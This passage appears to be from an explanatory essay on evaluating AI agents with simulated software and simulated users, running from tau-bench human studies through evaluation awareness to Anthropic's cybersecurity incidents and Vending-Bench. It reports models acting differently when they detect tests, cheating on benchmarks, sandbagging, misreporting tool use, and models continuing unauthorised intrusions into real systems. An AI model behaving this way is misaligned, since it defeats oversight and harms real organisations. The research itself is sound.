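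The best reason to expect errors to accumulate less than the ceiling allows is that agents can recover from them. Ross and colleagues prove that the total loss from mistakes grows only in proportion to the number of steps if the extra loss from any one mistake stays below a fixed limit, as it does when an expert could recover within a few steps. In Long and colleagues' tissue-box example, Trace2Env correctly left the box in the agent's hands. The agent checked what it was carrying, asked the game for help, found the right command and finished. Long and colleagues describe this single case but don't measure how often agents recover, and in the worked example the recovery rate made the difference between 37% and 55%.

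Most of the simulator's inexact replies seem to do little damage. In WebShop, the simulator matched 79% of replies, so if errors were independent, only about 9% of ten-step runs would contain no mismatch. Yet across the seven agents Li and colleagues tested, the actions chosen in the simulator succeeded in the original shop about two-thirds as often as the agents did when they shopped there directly. In ALFWorld, they succeeded 96% as often.

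Errors can also cancel out in the overall success rate. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5 completed 39% of WebShop tasks both in the original environment and in one simulator. But when they repeated its simulator actions in the original, only 73% of the tasks it had completed there still succeeded. For Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model, the overall rates were also close (14.5% and 16.5%), but only 34.5% of the tasks it had completed in the original still succeeded. When errors cancel, a simulator can therefore give a hospital a good estimate of an agent's overall success rate, but it is much less useful for predicting which patients the agent will fail.

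In the same study, agents' rankings in simulation were fairly close to their original rankings, with a correlation of 0.946 in WebShop and 0.846 in TextWorld, a text adventure. But the TextWorld simulator was far too easy for weak agents. The weakest agent appeared to solve 85 of 200 tasks in the simulator, and none of those successes carried over to the original game, while all 200 of GPT-5's successes did. Training the simulator to preserve agents' decisions, instead of only the wording of replies, cut the weakest agent's false successes from 85 to 19.

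The environments being simulated here are all games or an imitation shop, with rules that stay the same from one run to the next. A hospital's record system changes with every update, and staff change how they use it, so I expect a simulation of it to have a larger error per step, and that error to be harder to measure.

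## Simulated people compared with real people

To check simulated people against real ones, researchers have language models and people play the same role with the same agent, then compare how well the agent does with each. A hospital can check a copied record system by sending the same query to the copy and the original, but this doesn't work for a simulated patient because real patients answer the same question differently.

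*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* does this with tau-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, the customer is instructed to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, but to exchange only the thermostat if no keyboard has the right switches, lighting and size. The agent doesn't see these instructions. It has a database of orders, tools for changing them and a company policy to follow. When the conversation ends, a program passes the agent if the database is in the one correct state and the agent's replies contained the information the customer needed.

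A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers instead recruited 451 adults in the United States through a crowd-work site to play the role, and collected three conversations for each of the 165 tasks. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching as high as 77.8%. If the vendor's simulated patients raised the success rate by the same 14.2 points, a hospital with 200 arrivals a day would have about 28 more failed registrations each day than it expected.

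### The User-Sim Index

The User-Sim Index measures how closely a simulator resembles people by averaging six scores, each out of 100. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest, at 76.0. Comparing groups of people with each other gave 92.7, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100.

| Part of the index | What it compares | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People with other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 45.1 | 87.4 |
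| Information pattern | How much the customer reveals, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubt and certainty | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Outcome calibration | How often the agent succeeds at each level of difficulty | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Evaluation | Ratings of the agent after the conversation | 74.3 | 97.4 |
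| Index | Average of the six | 76.0 | 92.7 |

The first four parts use counts of words and patterns. For each count, the score is twice the smaller of the simulated and human values, divided by their sum, times 100. GPT-4o, for instance, was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. For outcome calibration, the researchers group tasks by difficulty, find the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, and subtract it from 100. They also subtract the average gap in survey ratings from 100.

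A single average can hide large differences between measures. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an index of only 61.9, but its outcome gap was 8.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people. It predicted this agent's success rate about as well as another group of people would have, even though it talked much less like a person.

### Customers who are too easy to serve

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number, the person playing the customer typed only the name and postcode, and later answered a question about the order with "I am not sure". The person needed eight turns to finish the conversation. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said straight away that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages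 had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

The person and GPT-4o also reacted differently when the agent opened the wrong flight reservation. The person repeated that it was wrong. GPT-4o apologised, said it didn't know the right number, and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong reservation anyway. A real customer who did that would have paid for bags on a flight they weren't asking about. GPT-4o proposed a change of plan in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people, although these figures cover whole conversations, not just replies to mistakes.

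*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared how 146 people and simulated users planned trips, meals, gifts and lessons. People more often worked step by step, while the simulated users tended to ask for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The people talked to a wider mix of assistants than the simulated users did, which may explain some of the difference.

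Four of the 31 tau-bench simulators had extra training to behave like users or to sound human. The agent succeeded less often with them than with people. The researchers think these simulators were just bad at following complicated instructions. If so, the lower success rate doesn't show that they were more demanding or realistic customers, and the agent wasn't necessarily at fault when it failed. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. It also put an average of 4.8 order numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers in each message, compared with 2.6 for people.

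The low index scores of these four simulators, from 46.9 to 67.2, support the researchers' explanation but don't prove it. The best of them, CoSER-8B, scored higher than several general-purpose models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro at 61.7.

Prompting a simulator to be more difficult doesn't reliably help either. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt, push back and get frustrated after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and it expressed less emotion. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small trial of one prompt, so a better prompt might work.

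### When the customer and the grader disagree

After each conversation, the people said whether the agent had completed their task. They judged it successful in 70.6% of the conversations that tau-bench's program had marked as failed. Of the conversations the program had marked as passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Some of these disagreements come from the program. It accepts only one final database state, even if another would satisfy the customer. Later audits also found errors in this version's tasks and grading. But customers can misjudge the outcome too. In the hospital, a patient could leave the desk satisfied even though the agent had entered the wrong date of birth.

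Company policy causes another kind of disagreement. The program passed 81% of the conversations in which the customer said that policy had prevented the task and that the agent had explained this. The agent may have done what the company wanted, but the customer still didn't get what they came for. With a single pass mark, this outcome looks the same as a completed exchange.

Using a simulated customer's opinion in place of the program would introduce a different error. Compared with the people who had talked to the agent, GPT-5.1 overrated its resemblance to a human by 55% of the rating scale and its overall performance by 18%. It also overstated their willingness to use the agent again. A vendor's report of high satisfaction among simulated patients is therefore weak evidence that real patients will be satisfied.

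### The people simulators represent worst

An average over all customers can also hide differences between groups. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 of tau-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was both the agent and the simulated customer. Most groups had about 40 people, who each did four tasks. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34. Its last column shows the average gap between simulated and human success rates across six levels of difficulty, so lower is better.

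| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| White Americans who speak Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| Indians | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenyans | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigerians | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference in success between the two American groups was statistically significant, but the differences between countries were not. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. The researchers recruited only white people for the first group and only Black people for the second, so the study can't fully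 separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups.

With simulated customers, the agent's success rate on these tasks was 50%. That is almost exactly right for the white American group and about 11 points too high for the Black American group. The close match for the white group partly reflects errors that cancel out, since the average gap for that group was still 11.7 points. The vendor's 91% might be a fair estimate if the hospital's patients resemble those the simulator represents well, but otherwise the hospital might only discover the problem through complaints.

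Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation understates success on the hardest tasks and overstates it on moderately difficult ones. The agent failed the hardest tasks in all five simulated runs but succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with Americans. It passed the moderate ones in three of five simulated runs but in only 39.0% of attempts with Americans. Some of this could be chance, because the researchers used the same simulated runs to sort the tasks by difficulty. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has about a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, which would place the task among the hardest. This problem affects the comparison between groups less, because all of them worked from the same pool of tasks.

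The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. In 62.2% of the failures with people, the customer was the main cause, often because of a misunderstanding or an incomplete request. A developer who reads only simulated transcripts will probably spend too much time on the agent's tool use and too little on helping it notice customers' misunderstandings.

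Describing the customer's background to the simulator had mixed effects. Giving it a typical Indian name and saying it was from Mumbai shrank the average gap for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent prompt for Kenya widened the gap by 8.6 points.

### Simulators that depend on the agent

*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (Teja, Talur and colleagues, 2026) found that how well a simulated customer follows its instructions depends on how the agent words its replies. Two agents that talk to the same simulated user may therefore face different flaws in the test.

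The researchers wrote 500 workflows for booking hotels, transport, meals and sightseeing. The simulated customer might have to ask for Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday, and switch to a taxi if every train was full. The instructions averaged about 929 words, and each workflow took between 11 and 38 steps. The researchers scripted which bookings would succeed and found that the agent made almost no mistakes, so nearly all the failures came from the customer.

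A simulator running on Qwen3 235B followed its instructions exactly in 62.8% of workflows when the agent said only which task had succeeded or failed, and in 92.8% when the agent also restated what it had just tried. In one workflow, the simulated customer had a list of five car models to request. It gave up after three when the agent gave the shorter replies, but when the agent repeated the name of each model, it went on to the fourth, which was available.

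Suppose two vendors' agents are equally good at registration, but only one reads each detail back to the patient. Simulated patients would keep to their instructions more often with that agent, so it could get a higher score. Real patients might also benefit from hearing their details repeated, but no people took part in the study, so it can't show whether repetition would help them as much as it helped the simulated patients.

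The simulators also made more mistakes as the workflows got longer. To reduce these errors, Teja and colleagues had the simulator write down, after each reply, what it had tried, what had happened and what to do next. Averaged over five styles of reply, this raised the share of workflows the simulator followed exactly from 80.0% to 93.5%. It also made the simulator much less sensitive to the agent's wording. Simulators still did worse on longer workflows, and the method made the smallest model less reliable.

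A simulator that follows a script perfectly may still behave unlike a person. Teja and colleagues point out that real users backtrack, which the paper's workflows don't allow. A patient might give the registration agent an old address, remember the new one two questions later, and then ask whether the first form has to be redone.

### A medical chatbot with and without people

Simulated users can also miss failures that depend on what people do with good advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. The chatbots' users had to describe symptoms, as the patients at a registration desk do, although the chatbots gave advice rather than operating a hospital's software.

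Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. They had to say what kind of care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their decision. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, then had language models play the patients.

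| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using chatbots did, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. A hospital that looked only at the models' own answers would have expected the chatbots to help a lot.

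Tests with simulated patients revealed part of the problem with naming relevant conditions, but none of the problem with the level of care. The rate of naming a relevant condition fell by 34 percentage points when the model had to get its information through a conversation, and by at least another 26 when a real person replaced the simulated patient.

The simulated patients were also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. Their success at choosing the right level of care was only weakly related to that of real people, and their success at naming conditions was not related. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never, whereas people given the same scenario varied. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios for each model.

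In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out something the model needed, and only seven of those people added more symptoms later. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of all conversations, about twice as often as people included one in their final answers. Choosing between conditions was difficult because the models suggested 2.21 per conversation on average, and only about a third of the suggestions were correct. The researchers told the simulated patients that they had no medical knowledge, but a language model can probably still recognise the right condition among the suggestions.

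The models date from 2024, so the percentages shouldn't be used to judge current chatbots. A newer model might ask better questions and get the missing symptoms from the patient, but a higher score when it works alone wouldn't show that it gets those symptoms.

### Evidence in favour of simulated users

SimulatorArena, a 2025 study by Dou, Galley and colleagues, had more encouraging results. It compared simulated users with people in maths tutoring and writing. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, simulators with user profiles tracked human ratings better than those without. The assistants in the study didn't have to change records through tools, so the result may not apply to a registration agent. The tau-bench researchers also cite SimulatorArena as evidence that profiles alone are unreliable, which fits the mixed results of their own prompt.

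The evidence against simulated users is also limited, because both tau-bench studies tested only one agent with people. They show that testing with simulated customers can give an inaccurate success rate for that agent, but they don't test whether it would rank several agents incorrectly. The psychiatric-intake agent described earlier, which trained on simulated patients and then did well with psychiatrists playing patients, is a small piece of evidence that simulated users can help with such comparisons. A hospital could reasonably use simulated patients to narrow ten agents down to two, then use a small sample of human conversations to correct the estimates, as a later section explains.

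Paid participants aren't real customers either. The people in both tau-bench studies were following written instructions and had no order of their own to lose, unlike the real customers of an AI-run shop discussed later. In the 451-person study, a language model screened the conversations and removed those in which the participant seemed careless, ignored the instructions or invented facts. This was sensible quality control, but real customers do misremember order numbers and change their minds, so agents may do worse with them than the 63.6% suggests. On the other hand, real customers may try harder than paid participants, for example by searching for a receipt when they need a refund.

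## When an agent can tell, or wrongly believes, that it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably in a test. A simulated patient who types in full sentences and never gets frustrated is easy to serve, but may also lead the agent to recognise that the patient isn't real. If the agent then behaves differently, its score will misrepresent how it would behave in real work, even if the simulated software and people are otherwise accurate.

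Detecting a test, saying so and acting on it are separate events. Suppose the vendor stages two patients with the same name and birthday. The agent may recognise that the pair was planted, and may or may not write this in its reasoning. It may then check both identities more carefully than usual, check them less carefully because no real patient can be harmed, or do what it would have done anyway. Only a change in behaviour distorts the vendor's result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness they measure.

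### How researchers measure awareness

The easiest way to measure whether an agent suspects it is in a test is to count how often it says so. A researcher, or more often another language model, reads the reasoning the agent writes before it acts and marks any remark about a test. This needs only the logs, but it misses cases where the agent recognises a test without mentioning it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, therefore treat the count as a lower bound. They point to earlier tests in which models that write no reasoning mentioned a test less than 1% of the time, although their behaviour did not clearly suggest that they were unaware of it.

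A model that doesn't say whether it suspects a test can be asked directly. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. All the models labelled too many transcripts as tests.

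EvalDetectBench, from the research group LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute, repeats the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Each model answers up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to harm anyone in the real world. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. The probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one was roughly 0.76 to 0.89, depending on the model. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

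These results depend partly on details that have little to do with awareness. Every model in one comparison judged transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, so a tester using real-use transcripts from another company's model would get a different result. The wording of the question also matters. GPT-5.4 usually classified transcripts from GDPval, a test of professional tasks, as coming from a benchmark. When asked about the motive behind the same transcripts, it almost always answered that somebody wanted a practical task done.

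Li and colleagues regard direct questioning as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

The third method examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to distinguish the activations produced by test prompts from those produced by ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this with six models, and the probes scored above 0.7 on the same scale for all six. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so researchers strengthen or weaken the pattern it found while the model is running and check whether the model's behaviour changes. This is called activation steering, and it requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital buying a commercial agent won't have.

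### When suspicion changes behaviour

Researchers can't tell from logs alone whether an agent's suspicion that it was in a test changed what it did. Suppose an agent behaves well in the runs where it writes that it is in a test, and badly in the others. The suspicion may have caused the good behaviour, or an absurd detail in the scene may have caused both. To find out which, researchers have to change the suspicion and keep the rest of the scene the same.

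The problem is acute in tests of agentic misalignment, which Anthropic described in 2025 as a risk that language models could become insider threats. These tests place an agent in a constructed scene where it can act against the organisation it works for. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested several open-weight models in such scenes and found that most almost never mentioned a test. Awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scene looked. It disappeared, even in capable models, when the researchers removed instructions telling the model to reflect on its own thinking. A tester who adds such instructions to make the logs more informative may therefore cause the suspicion that appears in them.

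In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reports experiments in which removing models' awareness of being tested made them commit more covert harmful acts, while adding it made them commit fewer. A clean result from a test the agent recognises would then overstate how safe the agent is.

Adding a sentence to the prompt is an easier way to alter an agent's belief about whether it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scene that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. When the prompt began by saying that the scene was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work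 took a few days and covered one scene, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, it suggests that a hospital can't assume a new version of an agent will ignore such cues because the previous version did.

OpenAI found an error in the opposite direction, with all six models it studied doing worse in a safety test than in real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in the test and in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models said they suspected a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

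The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this.

| What the agent took the test to measure | Success in the test |
|---|---|
| Respect for warnings (the correct answer) | 61.3% |
| Resistance to malicious instructions planted in its material | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

The second guess is easy to get wrong. An agent that finds a note telling it not to touch a file might take the note for an attacker's trick and conclude that it should ignore the instruction. In a follow-up experiment, Hsu and Arnesen told the models they were in an evaluation, and their performance did not change significantly. Performance rose substantially when the prompt named the correct objective and fell when it named the wrong one. The real cases only approximately matched the test, so other differences between the two settings may explain part of the original gap. The follow-up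 experiment avoids this problem because only the prompt changed.

Experiments on Qwen3-32B, an open model, suggest the same thing. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates runs in which the model wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions from runs in which it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply in the first group. Counting both remarks as "awareness" would hide this difference.

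Training can also tie bad behaviour to the presence of a grader. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained on badly designed automatic tests, many of which rewarded cheating. The model refused ordinary requests to help with terrorism or to escape onto the internet, but the researchers could get it to do these things when the prompt said it would be graded and the grader was plainly visible. A test that displayed its grader would therefore exaggerate the danger this model posed to ordinary users, while a test that hid its grader would understate the danger in a workplace where the model could see one. Many workplaces do contain something like a grader. For example, a hospital might score its registration agent on the number of completed records and let the agent see the score.

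### What developers reported in 2026

Recent models show more signs of being aware that they are in a test than their predecessors did. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic scores each transcript from its automated behaviour tests from 1 to 10 for this awareness, based partly on the model's internals. A score of 6 or more means an internal sign of awareness is connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

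The 43% seems to measure changed behaviour, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the report gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model would behave better or worse in real use, or by how much. The figure is a reason to widen the uncertainty around the safety results, but it can't be used to correct them.

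OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra says the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of being aware that it was being tested, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that this awareness in Chinese models rose from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months. One of them, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

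Anthropic's 2026 risk report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers think, according to Kumari's summary in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The report also considers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release.

### Tests built from real conversations

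One remedy is to build tests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, then have the new model write the next reply. Other models look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and count the known kinds. The researchers use these counts to forecast how common each known kind will be after release. Once the new model is in use, they check the forecast by having the same models grade its real conversations.

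A hospital could do something similar when its vendor updates the registration agent. It would take last month's conversations, stop each one just before the old agent replied, and see what the new agent writes. Because each conversation is real up to that point and the new agent writes only one reply, the test avoids the divergence that builds up over a long simulated run. But it can't show the new agent going wrong gradually over ten messages. Williams and colleagues say that preliminary experiments with several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates, but those estimates were for chat, where less can go wrong between messages than in a record system.

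The resulting tests are much harder to recognise. The table shows results for GPT-5.2, which produced all the replies, while separate copies of it judged whether each conversation came from a test. The last column counts runs in which the model's reasoning included a statement that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test, when asked | Stated awareness of an alignment test |
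|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Tests built from real use | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Invented scenes that tempt a model to scheme | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 0% |

The judges seemed to rely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. The two measures differed widely on SWE-Bench, which isn't an alignment test. The judges recognised every run as a test, while the model never mentioned an alignment test.

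Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older test, which used real prompts that had previously caused trouble, predicted it correctly in 7.

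For GPT-5.4, a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model, did about as well as the new method. The new method was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average, because many rates hardly changed. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the new method was closer in 8 of those. That is a respectable result for a hospital that wants to know what an update will change, but it is not much help in planning for an agent that stays the same.

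Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had looked something up. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. So the accuracy of this test, too, depended on how closely it replicated the product, even though the conversations were real and the model rarely seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

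Agents are harder to test this way because their tools change the systems they act on. The new model can't safely act on live systems, and nobody can fully reconstruct their state on the day of the original conversation. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model invent the tools' replies, as in the emulated tools described earlier, but gave it much more to work from: the original conversation, a copy of the code from that day, a collection of past tool replies and a read-only version of network services.

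They tried this on roughly 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees using Codex. They showed a judge model a real ending and a simulated one and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the judge and the simulator both ran on GPT-5.4, so a more capable agent might notice flaws that GPT-5.4 could not. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that models can spot inconsistent tool replies even in simulations built from real conversations, and that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

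The method can't find failures that are absent from past conversations. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million. A hospital buying its first agent has no earlier agent's conversations to use. It could start from recordings of its clerks, but patients may speak differently to a machine.

### Real systems mistaken for an exercise

An agent can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations while attempting security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve secret information from an invented target. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside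 company that ran the environment had left it connected to the internet.

Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs. Six of those runs reached real organisations, and the models' written reasoning shows how each responded to signs that the target was real.

| Model | What its reasoning made of the signs | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Recognised a real system each time; in two runs, concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise | Continued |
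| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Noted that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, then decided that it was still in a simulation | Continued |
| An internal research model, one run | Took the machines for simulated ones at first, then concluded that the target was real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 concluded that it was in an exercise partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. The date was correct, but the model took it as proof that the systems were staged. When real security software later reacted to its actions, the model took the software for a scripted part of the exercise and never reconsidered. Its actions affected 15 real systems. A registration agent reasoning this way could treat the correct date on a patient's form as evidence that the patient doesn't exist.

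Fortune (2026) reported that the models "broke out" of their test environment, but Anthropic says that the connection was already open and that no model deliberately tried to escape. Anthropic contrasts this with an incident at OpenAI earlier that month, in which models broke out of an isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It regards its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values.

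That seems fair for the runs in which the model had no reason to doubt the prompt. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised real systems and carried on. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 also fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed, because it went too far in carrying out its plan. Only the newest model stopped, and Anthropic says that even it went further than it should have first. As Anthropic points out, these were isolated incidents with different targets, so they can't show that newer models are safer. Six runs in 141,006 doesn't give a rate for this kind of mistake either, because a model can only make it if its search leads to something real.

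The same could happen in a hospital without any attack. Suppose the IT staff tell the registration agent that it is working on a practice copy and ask it to try merging duplicate records. If somebody has left the practice system connected to the live one, the agent will merge real patients' records while doing what it was told. The hospital should check every connection before the test, tell the agent which systems it may touch, and monitor the run as it happens. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were allowed would probably have kept its models off the internet. Telling the agent only that "this is a simulation" removes its main reason to stop if something goes wrong, and staff should not reuse that prompt in supervised tests with real patients.

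### Whether awareness invalidates a simulated result

Awareness of being tested does not always compromise the validity of testers' conclusions, although *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* argues that it does unless testers address it. When Hsu and Arnesen simply told models that they were in an evaluation, performance didn't change significantly, and Fable 5.1 cheated about as often with the warning as without it. Awareness in these cases was compatible with a fairly accurate result.

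Misbehaviour is still informative when the agent recognises the test. If the registration agent invents a phone number to complete a form, the hospital learns that it is capable of this, whether or not it believed the patient was real, and can add a check before any real patient arrives. The hospital can't conclude that the agent will do this as often at the real desk, as the version of Claude that misbehaved in front of a grader illustrates. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because an agent that is always careful and one that is careful only in tests will produce the same clean log.

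Test awareness can seriously distort comparisons between agents. In an unfinished benchmark of scenes that tempt agents to cheat, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. In other work, the two seemed to exploit weak graders and overstate their results about equally often. If that holds up, ranking them by the benchmark would mislead a buyer, because the difference exists mainly in benchmarks.

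An agent can also suspect a test during real use, so a prediction from test results has to account for how often it does so in each setting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor tests a hospital agent on 1,000 staged pairs of patients with the same name and birthday. The agent recognises 400 pairs as staged and never mixes up their records. It mixes up 12 of the other 600, a rate of 2%, which makes the overall rate in the test 1.2%. If the agent suspects a test in 10% of such cases in real use, the hospital should expect a rate of 1.8% there (90% × 2%). But this correction works only if suspicion made the agent more careful and if the agent was unaware of the test in the other 600 cases. The vendor can't confirm the second condition from the logs, since an agent can recognise a staged pair without saying so.

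Eliminating awareness of the test would not make a simulation accurate either. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* points out that a model may take a test for real work and still act differently in the real setting, because the test left out something about it. For example, a simulation with no locked patient records can't show how an agent would respond to one, even if the agent fully believes the patients are real.

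Ideally, the hospital would buy an agent that behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should do this, and should act as if the consequences may be real. The hospital can check for this consistency by running the same staged arrivals twice, once with an added sentence saying that they are part of a benchmark. If the agent mixes up fewer records with the sentence, its ordinary test results probably also overstate how well it will perform in real use. If nothing changes, the agent may be consistent, or it may have recognised the test both times.

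## One job in simulation and in reality: running a small shop

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, has had agents run small shops both in simulation and in reality. It published a simulated vending-machine business in February 2025, and by the end of March one of its agents was selling snacks to Anthropic's staff in San Francisco.

### The simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots that costs $2 a day to run. The agent researches products on the web, orders them from suppliers by email and sets prices. A second agent does the jobs that would be physical in a real shop, such as filling the machine and collecting the cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using information about real wholesalers.

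The program simulates customers' purchases with a formula. GPT-4o gives each product a reference price, a usual number of sales and a sensitivity to price. The program uses these to calculate each day's sales, adjusting for the weekday, month, weather and range of products. For example, a drink that sells ten cans a day at $2 and loses 1.5% of its sales for every 1% added to the price would sell seven at $2.40. Simulated customers never ask for a discount, and the machine can't sell more than it holds.

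The score is the agent's net worth at the end of the run, which includes cash, money still in the machine and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task did it once, over five hours.

| Shopkeeper | Average net worth | Lowest net worth |
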